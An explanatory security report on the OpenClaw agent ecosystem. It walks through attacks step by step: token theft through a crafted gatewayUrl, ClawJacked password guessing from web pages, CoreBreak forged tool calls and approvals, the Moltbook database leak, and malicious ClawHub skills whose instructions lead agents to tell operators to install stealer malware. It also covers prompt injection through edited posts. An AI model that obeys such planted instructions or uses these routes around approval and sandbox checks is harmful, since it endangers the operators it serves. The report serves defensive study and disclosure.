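SecurityScorecard's claim is therefore correct for the scripted Docker installation but not in general. Even in a container, a gateway that listens on all interfaces is exposed only if someone also publishes the container's port on a machine that the internet can reach. Docker makes this easy to do by accident. OpenClaw warns that traffic to published ports takes a separate route through the firewall, so an operator's rules for the machine itself may not apply.

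A gateway on loopback can also become public through a reverse proxy, a program that accepts outside connections and passes them on. If the proxy runs on the same machine, the gateway may treat every visitor as a trusted local program. OpenClaw now rejects logins that arrive through a local proxy the operator hasn't declared. It also refuses to start on any address other than loopback unless the operator has configured a token, password or other login.

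### CVE-2026-25253: a web page that obtains the token

A gateway kept on loopback does not appear in any scan, but its operator was still open to attack until the end of January 2026. The control page runs in the operator's browser, which stores the gateway's token after the first login. The page also accepted a setting in its own web address, called gatewayUrl, that determined which gateway it connected to. The project's advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), reports that the page did not check this value and connected as soon as it loaded.

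The attack goes as follows:

1. The operator, who has already logged in to the control page, clicks a prepared link or visits a malicious site.
2. The control page opens with a gatewayUrl that points to the attacker's server.
3. The page connects to that server and sends the stored token as part of its normal greeting.
4. The attacker uses the token to connect to the real gateway, with the victim's browser as the bridge if the gateway is on loopback.
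5. With the operator's authority, the attacker relaxes the sandbox and the rules on tools, then runs commands on the machine.

A loopback address blocks connections from other machines. It doesn't block step 3, because that connection goes out from a browser that is allowed to contact any server. It doesn't block step 4 either, because that request comes from a browser on the same machine, as in the code case that MITRE investigated.

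The flaw has a CVSS score of 8.8. Snyk's *Credential Exposure Affecting openclaw package* (2026) credits André Baptista and Mav Levin and dates the disclosure to 30 January. Since version 2026.1.29, the control page has asked the user to confirm a new gateway address before it connects. This keeps the token from being stolen silently, but a user who approves the prompt without reading it would still give the token away. The fix still let web pages open a connection to the local gateway, and less than a month later another team showed that a web page could do this without first stealing a token.

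### ClawJacked: guessing the password from a web page

Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) describes this second attack, known as ClawJacked. Browsers normally restrict what a page from one site can do with another, but they don't block WebSockets, the two-way connections the gateway uses, in the same way. A script on any web page could therefore connect to the gateway on the visitor's machine and try passwords.

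The gateway limited wrong guesses from remote connections, but it didn't limit, count or log wrong guesses from local ones. In the researchers' lab, a script in a browser made hundreds of guesses a second. After a correct guess, the script registered itself as a new device, which the gateway approved automatically because the connection was local. The researchers could then give the agent instructions, read its settings and logs, and list the other devices connected to it.

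A website can take over an agent this way only if a script can guess the password while the visitor keeps the page open, so Oasis Security's claim that any website could do it is a little too broad. At 500 guesses a second, a script can make 300,000 attempts in ten minutes, which would be enough to find many passwords that people choose for themselves. It would not be enough to find a long random token, which OpenClaw's set-up now generates by default.

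OpenClaw's developers rated the flaw as high severity and released a fix, version 2026.2.25, within 24 hours. The current software still approves direct local connections automatically and never locks out a local program, because a lockout could shut out the operator's own command-line tool. Instead, it slows down repeated failures and sets a separate limit for each website on guesses from web pages. The developers acknowledge that the slowdown won't stop an attacker who can open many local connections at once.

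### Moltbook: one missing setting behind 1.5 million agents

Patching OpenClaw doesn't protect the information that an agent has given to an online service. Moltbook, a social network where agents post and message each other, opened on 27 January 2026. Its founder wrote publicly that AI had produced all its code. Four days later, the cloud security company Wiz looked at the site and got into the database within minutes, according to its report *Hacking Moltbook*.

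The researchers began by reading the scripts that every visitor's browser downloads. One contained the address of Moltbook's database, hosted by a company called Supabase, and a key to it. Supabase intends such keys to be public and relies on row-level security, a set of rules about which records each caller may read or change. Moltbook had not set any of these rules, so the public key gave access to the whole database.

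The database held login tokens for 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. In some of the conversations, agents had sent each other keys for OpenAI's services, so the leak also exposed accounts outside Moltbook. The database also showed that only about 17,000 people owned the agents, an average of 88 each.

A stranger could also rewrite any post on Moltbook. This was more serious than it would be on a social network for people, because thousands of agents read the posts, and an attacker could have exposed them all to a prompt injection by editing a popular one.

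Wiz first contacted Moltbook's maintainer at 21:48 UTC on 31 January. By 23:29 the maintainer had closed the tables Wiz reported, and by 00:13 had closed more. The researchers then found that they could still change posts, and later found three more open tables. The maintainer applied the last fix at 01:00. Jamieson O'Reilly, the researcher who later became OpenClaw's security adviser, had independently found the same misconfiguration. Because Moltbook runs as a single service, these repairs protected every user without anyone having to install an update.

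### CoreBreak: tools that ran without the model

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented a group of flaws under the name CoreBreak. They found products from Amazon, Google and Vercel in which the software could run a tool that the model had not called. Instructions telling the model to refuse dangerous requests had no effect, because the model was not involved in the decision. trackr.live's *CoreBreak* compares the cases and criticizes press coverage for treating them as one attack, since each requires something different from the attacker.

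Amazon's flaw was in the Bedrock AgentCore harness, a hosted service that runs agents for customers. A caller sends the harness a list of messages. If the last message contained a block in the format that models use for tool calls, the harness ran the named tool as if the model had requested it. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), only callers who had already logged in could exploit the flaw, and they could run only tools that the customer had connected to that harness. For instance, an employee allowed to question an agent about a database could have written the agent's database commands directly.

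Google's flaw was in its Agent Development Kit, where developers can require a person to approve a tool call before it runs. OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) lists three missing checks: whether the tool belonged to that agent, whether it needed approval, and whether the approved inputs matched the original request. An attacker who could insert events into the session's history could therefore forge an approval or attach a real one to different inputs. The severity score of 9.3 is based on an attacker with no privileges, but whether an outsider can reach the history depends on how the developer built the application. According to trackr.live, records from before the fix don't prove that the tool call a person approved was the one that ran.

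Vercel's two flaws were in packages that connect its agent software to the coding agents Codex and OpenCode. The agent's code runs in a sandbox and requests tools on the host machine through a relay. The relay accepted requests from any program whose command line contained the path of an approved script, and a hostile program in the sandbox could easily include that path. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail*, an attacker already needed code in the sandbox, for example through a malicious software dependency. The system also had to run Linux and have an active session and at least one host tool. The flaw's severity score is 6.3. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64651* (2026) describes the same weakness in the other package. Vercel fixed the Codex package by replacing the command-line check with a single-use authorization that must match the tool and inputs the model actually requested.

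trackr.live found no public evidence that anyone had used these flaws in a real attack. Vercel released its fixes on 10 July and Google on 16 July, and their users had to install them. Amazon had corrected its hosted service for everyone by 31 July, but not Strands, the open-source library underneath it. Strands still runs a tool call that it finds in the last message, since the feature lets an interrupted agent resume, and its documentation tells developers to treat the message history as trusted. People who build on Strands directly have to keep strangers' tool calls out of that history themselves.

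Customers of a hosted service can't inspect the repaired code, so trackr.live suggests that they test Amazon's fix by sending a forged request for a nonexistent tool on their own harness. The service should reject the request, but accepting it would do no harm. Hosted services are also still exposed to the older kind of attack. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents* (Eswar, 2026) describes a later attack chain in the same Amazon service, in which one malicious prompt could lead to stolen credentials and the takeover of other agents in the customer's account and region.

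### Limits on live systems

Oasis Security could test its attack in a lab because anyone can install OpenClaw. Outsiders couldn't install Moltbook, so Wiz had to test the live service, which held real people's data. Researchers in that position generally look at only as much data as they need to establish the flaw, delete it afterwards, and don't use any credentials they find. These limits are largely customary, but a researcher who exceeds them may lose legal protection.

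The limits affect what scans can measure. Censys recorded only the page that each gateway showed to any visitor. It would have had to break into the 21,639 gateways to learn how many had a weak password or an exploitable flaw. The researcher in MITRE's infrastructure case went further and ran commands through a stranger's agent. That proved how serious the exposure was, but few operators would have agreed to it.

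Wiz mostly kept within the limits. Its published sample queries fetch three or five records at a time, it reported the problem within minutes of reaching the maintainer, and it says it deleted all the data. It describes what an attacker could do with the agents' tokens but doesn't report having logged in with any. It did read some private messages, which is how it found the OpenAI keys. A stricter researcher would have stopped after confirming that the table was open, but then the people whose keys had leaked might not have known to replace them.

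Wiz also replaced the text of a live post with a note that this was a disclosure test, to prove that it could edit posts. It couldn't restore the original because the maintainer had by then blocked the access it needed, and Moltbook deleted the post a few hours later. The researchers could have edited a post of their own instead, since anyone could publish on Moltbook.

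## How do researchers audit a skill marketplace, and how reliable are their counts?

A skill is a folder of public files, so researchers can download a whole marketplace and study it without touching anyone's live system. Several teams did so between December 2025 and mid-2026. Published figures for the share of bad skills range from 0.16 to 46.8 per cent. Some of that spread comes from the choice of marketplace, but much comes from what each team counted as bad.

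### From a full download to a confirmed case

For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious. They collected the skills in January 2026 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two sites that index skills stored on GitHub. One site supplied its list page by page, but the other offered only a search box, so the team's software ran searches that worked through the alphabet.

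Researchers then remove duplicates, because the same skill often appears on several sites. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) computed a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, for each skill, which reduced about 296,000 downloads to 238,180 distinct skills. Hashing merges only identical copies, so a copy with one changed word counts as a new skill. In a technical report from the security company Snyk, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) counted each pairing of author and skill name once, so they counted a skill again if an attacker republished it under a new account.

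Auditors then scan the remaining skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues searched scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that collects passwords or code that downloads and runs another program. They used a language model to read the instructions, because fixed patterns work badly on ordinary prose. This stage flagged 4,287 skills.

Suspicious code can be harmless, since a skill may read a password to log in to a service its user has chosen. The team therefore ran every flagged skill in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and keys, and recorded which files it opened and what it sent out. Of these skills, 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers reviewed each one separately and confirmed it as malicious only if both judged that it was at least probably malicious. Most of the skills they rejected were legitimate tools whose normal work looks suspicious, such as password managers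 and security testing programs.

Finally, the team reported the 157 skills, and the sites removed all of them. The paper treats the removals as independent confirmation, but they are weak evidence, because a site that deletes whatever researchers report would also have removed all 157.

The count of 157 is a minimum. The team reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and judged 1.9 per cent of them to be attacks that the test had missed, which suggests nearly 80 more among all 4,130. Another 93.2 per cent of the sample contained code that waits for a trigger that did not occur during the 60-second run. The paper doesn't establish how many of those triggers were harmful. If most were, the true total would be in the thousands. The team also never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

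### The yahoofinance skill

The instruction file of yahoofinance, a skill published on ClawHub in early 2026, described a tool for looking up share prices that would work only after the user installed a helper program. It directed Windows users to one outside website and Mac users to another. The skill itself contained no harmful program. Suwansathit and colleagues found that it had no finance functions and that its only purpose was to get the agent to pass on this false prerequisite.

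Because OpenClaw treats a loaded skill's text like the operator's own instructions, the agent told the operator to install the helper. An operator who trusted the agent then ran the installer by hand, so OpenClaw's rules about which commands an agent may run didn't apply. The attacker didn't need a bug in the software, and a digital signature on the skill wouldn't have helped, because the files were exactly what the publisher meant to distribute.

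OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* lists yahoofinance among several malicious skills from one publisher, most of them posing as tools for YouTube or Twitter. VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, examined a very similar skill from another publisher, named "Yahoo Finance", in *From Automation to Infection* (2026). No antivirus engine flagged the skill's files, but several flagged the program that it told Windows users to download. The Mac version was Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

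Antivirus engines compare files with known harmful programs, and code scanners look for dangerous operations. A sentence that asks the user to install something from a link contains neither, and many legitimate skills include a similar sentence. Whether the request is harmful depends on what the link leads to, which the attacker can change after the scan.

This type of attack is common. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) classifies 82 malicious skills disguised with an innocent purpose, 34 of them as installers for harmful software. Among the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed, 84.2 per cent of the harmful elements were in the instruction file and only 8.5 per cent in scripts. Many skills contain no scripts for a code scanner to read. Holzbauer and colleagues found scripts in 44 per cent of ClawHub's skills and in no more than 16 per cent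 of those from the other sources.

A scanner built on a language model can read a skill's instructions too. VirusTotal's scanner did, and it detected the false prerequisite in "Yahoo Finance". But such a scanner also has to distinguish malicious skills from thousands of legitimate ones that require users to install software.

### ClawHavoc

In early February 2026, the security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. Its report, *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026), attributes 335 of them to a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. Those 335 used the same kind of false prerequisite as yahoofinance. Of the malicious skills, 111 posed as cryptocurrency tools and 57 as YouTube utilities. Another 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's command-line program, to catch people who mistyped it.

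Of the other six, two contained working code for searching a betting market, with a backdoor hidden in the middle. Three prompted users to install a fake login tool, and one posed as a weather service and sent out the agent's stored credentials.

By the same days, VirusTotal had analysed 3,016 skills and found 314 malicious ones from one account. The harmful Windows and Mac programs it describes have the same fingerprints as those in Koi's report, so the two companies were largely counting the same campaign. VirusTotal's count is therefore not independent confirmation of Koi's, and the two totals can't be added together.

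By 16 February Koi's count of malicious skills had more than doubled, to 824. ClawHub had grown faster, to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from 11.9 to 7.7 per cent.

Researchers who download a marketplace after a clean-up can undercount its malicious skills, because they see only those that were not removed. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing scanners, includes deleted skills rebuilt from the change history of the repository that stored them. Its 703 confirmed malicious skills from ClawHub came from only 50 accounts. The skill count helps estimate an operator's chance of picking a malicious skill at random, but the account count is more useful to a moderator deciding whom to ban.

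### Comparing the main studies

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported that 26.1 per cent of skills on skills.rest and skillsmp.com were vulnerable. A study carried out a month later, also with Yi Liu as a lead author, drew on the same sites and confirmed 157 skills as malicious, or 0.16 per cent. The vulnerable share was about 160 times the confirmed malicious share.

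Most of the gap comes from the definition. The earlier study counted a skill as vulnerable if it contained deliberate malice, careless code or a pattern that could enable harm, and acknowledged that its scanner couldn't reliably tell these apart. A skill could count as vulnerable just for not specifying the exact version of a software library. Among the security-testing skills in one sample, 67.4 per cent counted as vulnerable, partly because their legitimate work resembles an attack. The narrower group of skills with high-severity patterns, which the study says strongly suggest malicious intent, still made up 5.2 per cent of the total. The study also left out 7,353 skills, some of them possibly malicious, because their repositories had disappeared.

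Beurer-Kellner and colleagues ran a scanner on 3,984 skills and found at least one critical issue in 534 and issues of other severities in 1,467. They confirmed 76 as malicious by hand but didn't have time to check everything the scanner flagged, so 76 is also a minimum. This incomplete check probably explains most of the difference from Koi, which found 341 malicious skills on the same marketplace in the same week. The Snyk scanner flagged 10.9 per cent of ClawHub's skills for suspicious downloads, close to the 11.9 per cent that Koi found malicious.

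The title of Snyk's blog post about the study, as Holzbauer and colleagues cite it, contains the phrase "1467 Malicious Payloads". The technical report doesn't support that count. It classes the 1,467 as skills with security issues, many of which would be bad practice, and confirms about a twentieth as many as malicious.

A later study, *MalSkills* (2026), scanned 150,108 skills from seven registries and flagged 620. Reviewers manually confirmed 400 of those as malicious.

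| Study | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857, all of ClawHub | Malicious skills, confirmed by a researcher | 341 (11.9%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984, from ClawHub | Critical issues found by a scanner | 534 (13.4%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | The same 3,984 | Malicious skills, confirmed by hand | 76 (1.9%) |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132, from two indexes | Malice, carelessness or risky patterns | 26.1% |
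| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380, from the same two indexes | Harmful behaviour, confirmed by running and review | 157 (0.16%) |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108, from seven registries | Malicious skills, confirmed by hand | 400 (0.27%) |

Koi's figure of 11.9 per cent for ClawHub in February 2026 is much higher than the other confirmed figures. It and the 0.16 per cent for the two indexes can both be right, because the indexes list skills that developers keep on GitHub, and the team collected them before the ClawHavoc campaign became known. Neither figure is a good estimate for agent skills in general.

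### Scanners that disagree

Marketplaces now show scan results to their users, so Holzbauer and colleagues could compare scanners. The security company Socket's scanner flagged the lowest share of skills, 3.8 per cent on the marketplace Skills.sh, and OpenClaw's own scanner flagged the highest, 41.9 per cent on ClawHub. If a skill is counted as suspicious when any of a marketplace's scanners flagged it, the share for ClawHub is 46.8 per cent, the highest figure in this literature.

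The two ends of that range come from different marketplaces, but the choice of scanner accounts for much of the gap. When the team ran Cisco's scanner on both, it flagged 16.7 per cent of skills on ClawHub and 14.0 per cent on Skills.sh. On ClawHub, OpenClaw's scanner flagged two and a half times as many skills as Cisco's.

Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills on Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 skills, but only one scanner flagged 6,032 of those. All five flagged 33, or 0.12 per cent. Socket's scanner flags so few skills that this overlap could have been at most about 4 per cent. If the scanners had flagged skills independently at their usual rates, the overlap would have been less than one skill, so they do detect something in common. Still, a user who sees a warning from one scanner can't expect another to confirm it.

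The researchers then checked whether flagged skills still looked suspicious alongside the rest of the project they came from. A skill that reads cloud passwords, for example, looks alarming on its own but may be normal in a project for managing cloud servers. They randomly drew 3,000 cases that both Cisco's scanner and their own language-model scanner had rated as serious, and could download the projects for 2,887 of them. A language model compared each skill with its project's documentation and code. Only 15 of the 2,887 cases, or 0.52 per cent, remained suspicious.

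The result is good evidence that scanners raise many false alarms, but 0.52 per cent probably underestimates the share of flagged skills that are malicious. The sample leaves out ClawHub, where researchers had found most of the known malware, because its skills don't come with a GitHub project. An attacker can also write a project to match a malicious skill. The model received at most 100 lines from each of up to three code files, but the backdoor Koi found in the betting-market skills was around line 180. Two reviewers checked a sample by hand and judged all 18 available projects harmless, but a sample that small could easily miss a malicious share of 10 per cent.

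### What share of warnings is right?

Even a fairly accurate scanner gives mostly false warnings if few skills are malicious. Suppose a hypothetical marketplace has 10,000 skills, of which 100 (1 per cent) are malicious, and a scanner catches 90 per cent of the malicious skills but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The scanner would flag 90 malicious skills and 495 harmless ones.

The scanner flags 90 malicious skills and 495 harmless ones, so about 15 per cent of its 585 warnings are correct. If it flagged only 1 per cent of harmless skills, it would give 99 false warnings, and about 48 per cent of all its warnings would be correct.

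Researchers often test scanners on collections in which half the skills are malicious. The first scanner, unchanged, would be right in 95 per cent of its warnings on such a collection. Liu, Chen and colleagues report 99.6 per cent for their combined process, measured on 150 malicious and 150 harmless skills. That figure doesn't apply to a marketplace where one skill in several hundred is malicious.

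Small tests on harmless skills can also make a scanner look more reliable than it is. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that their critical-level checks flagged none of the 100 most used skills on Skills.sh. A scanner that wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless skills would still flag none in a sample of 100 about one time in twenty, and in the illustrative marketplace fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct.

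A low rate of false alarms matters most here, and *MalSkills* suggests that one is achievable. Its reviewers confirmed 65 per cent of the skills it flagged, even though confirmed malicious skills were only 0.27 per cent of the total, because false alarms came to about 0.15 per cent of all the skills scanned. The study can't measure how many malicious skills it missed, and the registries had not yet confirmed its reports when it appeared.

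### Moderation on ClawHub

ClawHub began scanning uploads with VirusTotal in February 2026, after the first reports of malicious skills. Verma (2026) explains in *OpenClaw Turns to VirusTotal After Malicious Skills Expose Agent Security Gaps* that the marketplace automatically approves skills marked as safe and shows suspicious ones with a warning. According to Unit 42, it blocks downloads of skills flagged as malicious. ClawHub also added its own scanner, ClawScan.

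Authors can appeal a flag by requesting another scan. In a spring 2026 post, OpenClaw reported that its team had closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub in a month, and that around 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the automated system had wrongly flagged as "suspicious".

That is about two thirds of the issues, but it doesn't mean that two thirds of the flags were wrong, because the 700 were moderation issues rather than flags. Honest authors also have more reason to appeal than attackers, who can open new accounts, and many wrongly flagged authors may not have appealed. When Holzbauer and colleagues collected their data, OpenClaw's scanner was flagging 5,973 skills, about thirteen times the number of appeals in that month. The appeals do show that false alarms were common enough to take up much of the moderators' time, as expected from the base-rate example.

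The same system also missed real attacks. OpenSourceMalware welcomed the VirusTotal scans, but its *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* described a campaign that got past them by keeping its malware on other sites. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two installed password-stealing software on Macs through a false prerequisite, the method Koi had described three months earlier. One of these two had received a pass. Another skill exploited a limit on what the scanners would read. ClawHub deleted all five and banned the accounts. *MalSkills* found 262 previously unreported malicious skills in ClawHub and two other registries that advertise security checks.

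Stricter scanning would catch more of these skills, but it would also produce more appeals. Unit 42 and Koi have a commercial interest in concluding that marketplace scanning isn't enough, since Unit 42's parent company sells Koi's security product. The skills they describe are still real, and ClawHub deleted the five, which supports Unit 42's account of them.

### Faked popularity

Operators who can't judge a skill's contents may rely on its download count. Attackers can inflate that count, as the researchers in MITRE's marketplace case showed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw many malicious skills with high download counts before the skills were removed. iTnews' *Under malware threat, runaway AI agent project OpenClaw turns to Google's VirusTotal* reports that Jason Meller of the password manager company 1Password found a very popular "Twitter" skill that required a malicious download.

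*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90 per cent of the most popular skills in a sample of 2,500 from ClawHub failed its audit. The audit is very strict. Its first stage blocks a skill if any one of several automated checks flags it, so the result doesn't mean that 90 per cent of popular skills are malicious. On Skills.sh, scanners flagged 16.2 per cent of skills with more than 1,000 installations and 19.3 per cent of all skills, so popularity made little difference there.

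An agent that chooses its own skills is open to similar tricks. In *Agent Skill Security*, Badhe, Chung and Tiwari (2026) list fake ratings and endorsements written into a skill's description, which the model reads when choosing. They also describe attackers publishing many slightly different copies of a skill to crowd alternatives out of search results.

### Skills that change after the audit

An audit covers the files that existed on one day. Skills.sh stores no copies of the skills it lists. Both Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory's command-line tool download skills from GitHub when a user installs them. If a developer renames a GitHub account, a stranger can sometimes register the old name, recreate the repository and supply new contents to everyone who then installs the skill from the marketplace.

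Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned repositories open to such a takeover, which together supplied 121 skills. Most had few users, but one had 2,032 downloads. The researchers registered the old account names and kept them so that nobody else could take them. Because they had to create each account by hand, they checked only repositories with at least five stars, so there may be more vulnerable repositories. ClawHub stores and distributes its own copies of skills, which largely protects it from this attack.

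A publisher can also make a skill harmful through an ordinary update. Badhe and colleagues point out that a new version inherits the trust that earlier versions earned, even if it asks for more permissions or contains different instructions. A marketplace can scan the new version and compare it with the previous one.

An audit of a skill's published files can't show everything the skill will do if it fetches instructions or data from elsewhere each time it runs. One of the five skills that Unit 42 found, called money-radar, claimed to compare banks and brokers. Before answering any question, it downloaded a list of about 60 products with links that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the agent's financial advice at any time without changing the skill on ClawHub.

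Honest publishers also write skills that fetch instructions from elsewhere. Moltbook's own skill had agents check regularly for a new version of its instructions and install it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that whoever ran Moltbook could have used this to send malicious instructions to every agent on the site. They found that 2.9 per cent of ClawHub's skills relied on outside content that could change the agent's behaviour, compared with 21 per cent of the skills they had confirmed as malicious.

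Holzbauer and colleagues recommend that marketplaces keep a fixed copy of every skill. This would prevent repository takeovers, but it wouldn't have stopped money-radar, because its product list was stored outside the skill's files. Unit 42 suggests monitoring which outside addresses a skill contacts and comparing them with its documentation. That would reveal undocumented connections, but money-radar's instruction file listed the site it used.

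## What did OpenClaw's own threat model foresee, and what did auditors find?

OpenClaw publishes two threat models. The short one mainly sets out whom the software trusts, while the longer one, dated 4 February 2026, lists expected attacks. Auditors reported hundreds of flaws in the software over the next ten weeks, so the list can be checked against their findings.

### The threat model of 4 February 2026

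The longer document, OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), is named after ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, but MITRE did not write the document. It groups the threats it identifies under the catalogue's headings, such as "initial access" and "persistence", and includes data-flow diagrams, which show where data enters a system and where it goes next.

The main diagram has five trust boundaries:

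1. Channel access: the gateway checks who sent a chat message and whether a connecting program has a valid login.
2. Session isolation: the software keeps each person's conversation with the agent separate.
3. Tool execution: the agent's commands run in a container or, subject to approval, directly on the machine.
4. External content: the software marks web pages, emails and similar text as coming from outside before the language model reads them.
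5. Supply chain: ClawHub checks the skills that people publish.

OpenClaw's threat model lists six data flows. Messages go from the chat channels to the gateway and from there to the agent. The agent sends requests to its tools and to outside websites, and sends replies to the channels. Skills go from ClawHub to the agent. The model doesn't list flows from a web browser to the gateway or from one agent to another, and auditors found flaws on both routes.

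The document then describes 22 threats. Each entry gives the attacker's likely method, the existing defences, the remaining risk and a recommendation. The entry on token theft, for example, describes an attacker who steals login tokens from configuration files. File permissions were the only defence, and the authors considered the remaining risk high because OpenClaw stored the tokens as plain text. They also wrote that OpenClaw could detect direct prompt injection but did not block it, and that ClawHub's moderation checked a skill's name, description and file paths but not its code.

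OpenClaw's threat model gives likelihood and impact ratings for only 13 of its 22 threats. Three are rated critical overall: direct prompt injection, malicious skills on ClawHub, and skills that steal passwords and keys. The ratings aren't entirely consistent. Skills that steal passwords and keys and unauthorised commands on the operator's machine both have medium likelihood and critical impact, yet the first threat is rated critical and the second high. Under OpenClaw's guide for people who want to add threats, that combination is a high risk.

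The analysis ends with three attack chains. In the first, an attacker publishes a malicious skill, gets it past moderation and steals credentials. In the second, the attacker injects a prompt, bypasses command approval and runs commands. In the third, the attacker plants instructions on a web page, and the agent fetches the page, follows the instructions and sends data to the attacker.

### An outside researcher among the authors

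OpenClaw (2026) added its threat model to its public code repository on 8 February. The record of the change lists Jamieson O'Reilly as a co-author. The same change gave O'Reilly, who until then had examined OpenClaw from outside, the title "Security & Trust".

Someone with experience of attacking the system helped to write the threat model, so the developers' inexperience can't fully explain what it leaves out. Lack of time may explain some of the omissions. The schedule on OpenClaw's trust page allows two weeks for starting the threat model and puts the review of the whole codebase in weeks 5 to 12, so the threat model predates any systematic reading of all the code.

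### The study of 470 advisories

Suwansathit and colleagues collected 470 advisories dated between 31 January and 15 April 2026. They assigned each to one of ten attack surfaces, according to where in OpenClaw the vulnerable operation occurred, and compared the code before and after selected fixes to find the causes. They had counted 190 advisories in February.

| Attack surface | What it covers | February | April | Share in April |
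|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Logins, roles and permissions of connecting programs | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Message channels | Checks on senders and messages from 15 chat and phone platforms | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | The filter that decides which commands may run | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | Tools for files, web requests and browsing | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container | The sandbox around the agent's commands | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
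| Skills and plug-ins | Installing and loading add-ons | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Agent context | All the text that the language model reads | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host operating system | The operator's files, shell and network | 0 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Model provider | The connection to the company running the model | 0 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Agent-to-agent messages | Messages between cooperating agents | 0 | 1 | 0.2% |

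The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with 7 critical and 47 high. The container had 2 critical and 14 high.

The study's second axis is the stages of an attack, which the researchers adapted from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional systems. They took five of its stages and added "context manipulation", in which the attacker changes what the language model reads to make it request harmful actions. This stage, which they call new, is absent from ATT&CK, but ATLAS already includes prompt injection, as OpenClaw's threat model shows. The researchers mark which surfaces an attacker could use at each stage but don't count the advisories at each stage, so only the surfaces can be compared by number of advisories.

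The 470 are probably the published advisories, without the reports that OpenClaw rejected. That is consistent with the 535 advisories OpenClaw had published by 30 April. The paper attributes the first 73, up to 16 February, to a coordinated audit. But AISLE, the largest contributor, reported only about a fifth of what seem to be the same 73, so they look more like the work of several people working separately.

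The analysis of causes covers fewer advisories than the headline total. Several passages still use the February counts, such as 35 advisories for message channels instead of 119. The classification is also a little inconsistent. The February column lists no flaw in agent-to-agent messages, although the paper discusses one in detail and dates its advisory to that month. An advisory that affects two surfaces could reasonably go in either row.

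### Comparing the two

The counts in the last column below cover whole surfaces, so they include flaws other than the attack named in the row.

| Group | Attack | In the threat model | What auditors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseen | Malicious skills | High likelihood, critical impact | 28 advisories on skills and plug-ins, and hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub |
| Foreseen | Prompt injection | High likelihood; critical impact if direct, high if indirect | 11 advisories on agent context |
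| Foreseen | Bypass of command approval | Medium likelihood, high impact | 77 advisories on command policy |
| Foreseen in part | Manipulated tool inputs | Listed but not rated | 69 advisories on tool dispatch |
| Foreseen but rated low | Spoofed senders | Low likelihood, high impact | 119 advisories on message channels |
| Absent or nearly so | Web pages reaching the local gateway | No entry | CVE-2026-25253 and ClawJacked |
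| Absent or nearly so | Privilege levels inside the gateway | No entry | Some of the 121 gateway advisories |
| Absent or nearly so | Container escape | The container appears only as a defence | 39 advisories on the container |
| Absent or nearly so | Agent-to-agent messages | No entry | 1 advisory |

The gateway, the container and agent-to-agent messages account for 161 advisories, or 34 per cent. That is only a rough measure of what the threat model missed, because some gateway flaws match its entries, such as token theft, and some flaws on the other surfaces match no entry.

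### The attacks the authors expected

OpenClaw's threat model rated malicious skills as highly likely, but they were already appearing when it was written. ClawHub's moderation rules, which the document reproduces, already listed a fake "authenticator" tool by name as known to be bad, and Koi was finding its 341 malicious skills at about the same time. The threat model described the general attack correctly, and the ClawHavoc campaign followed its first attack chain fairly closely. The main difference was that the threat model described skills with hidden malicious code, whereas most of the harmful skills found later relied on written instructions.

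The 28 advisories on skills and plug-ins are poor evidence about the threat from malicious skills, because they concern faults in OpenClaw's own code. One critical fault, for example, let a plug-in write outside its folder during installation. When a skill is malicious, ClawHub deletes it and doesn't need to publish an advisory.

Direct prompt injection and malicious skills shared the highest rating in OpenClaw's threat model, but only 2.3 per cent of the advisories came from the agent's context. This doesn't show that OpenClaw overrated the threat, because its reporting rules explain much of the gap. An earlier version of the security policy put prompt injection attacks out of scope, so a researcher who only talked an agent into doing something harmful would not have received an advisory. The cases that did receive one also involved a software fault. In one, OpenClaw copied descriptive data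 from a Slack channel into the agent's basic instructions, where the language model would give it more weight than an ordinary message.

The threat model's entry on command approval best matches the advisories. It lists disguised commands as an expected attack and states that OpenClaw did not put commands into a standard form before checking them. Suwansathit and colleagues trace the flaws in command approval to the same weakness. The filter checked a command's text, but the shell, the program that runs the command, could interpret that text differently. Between 22 and 24 February alone, OpenClaw fixed three bypasses of this kind. One relied on programs that contain many smaller programs, so an operator who approved one harmless use could unknowingly approve others.

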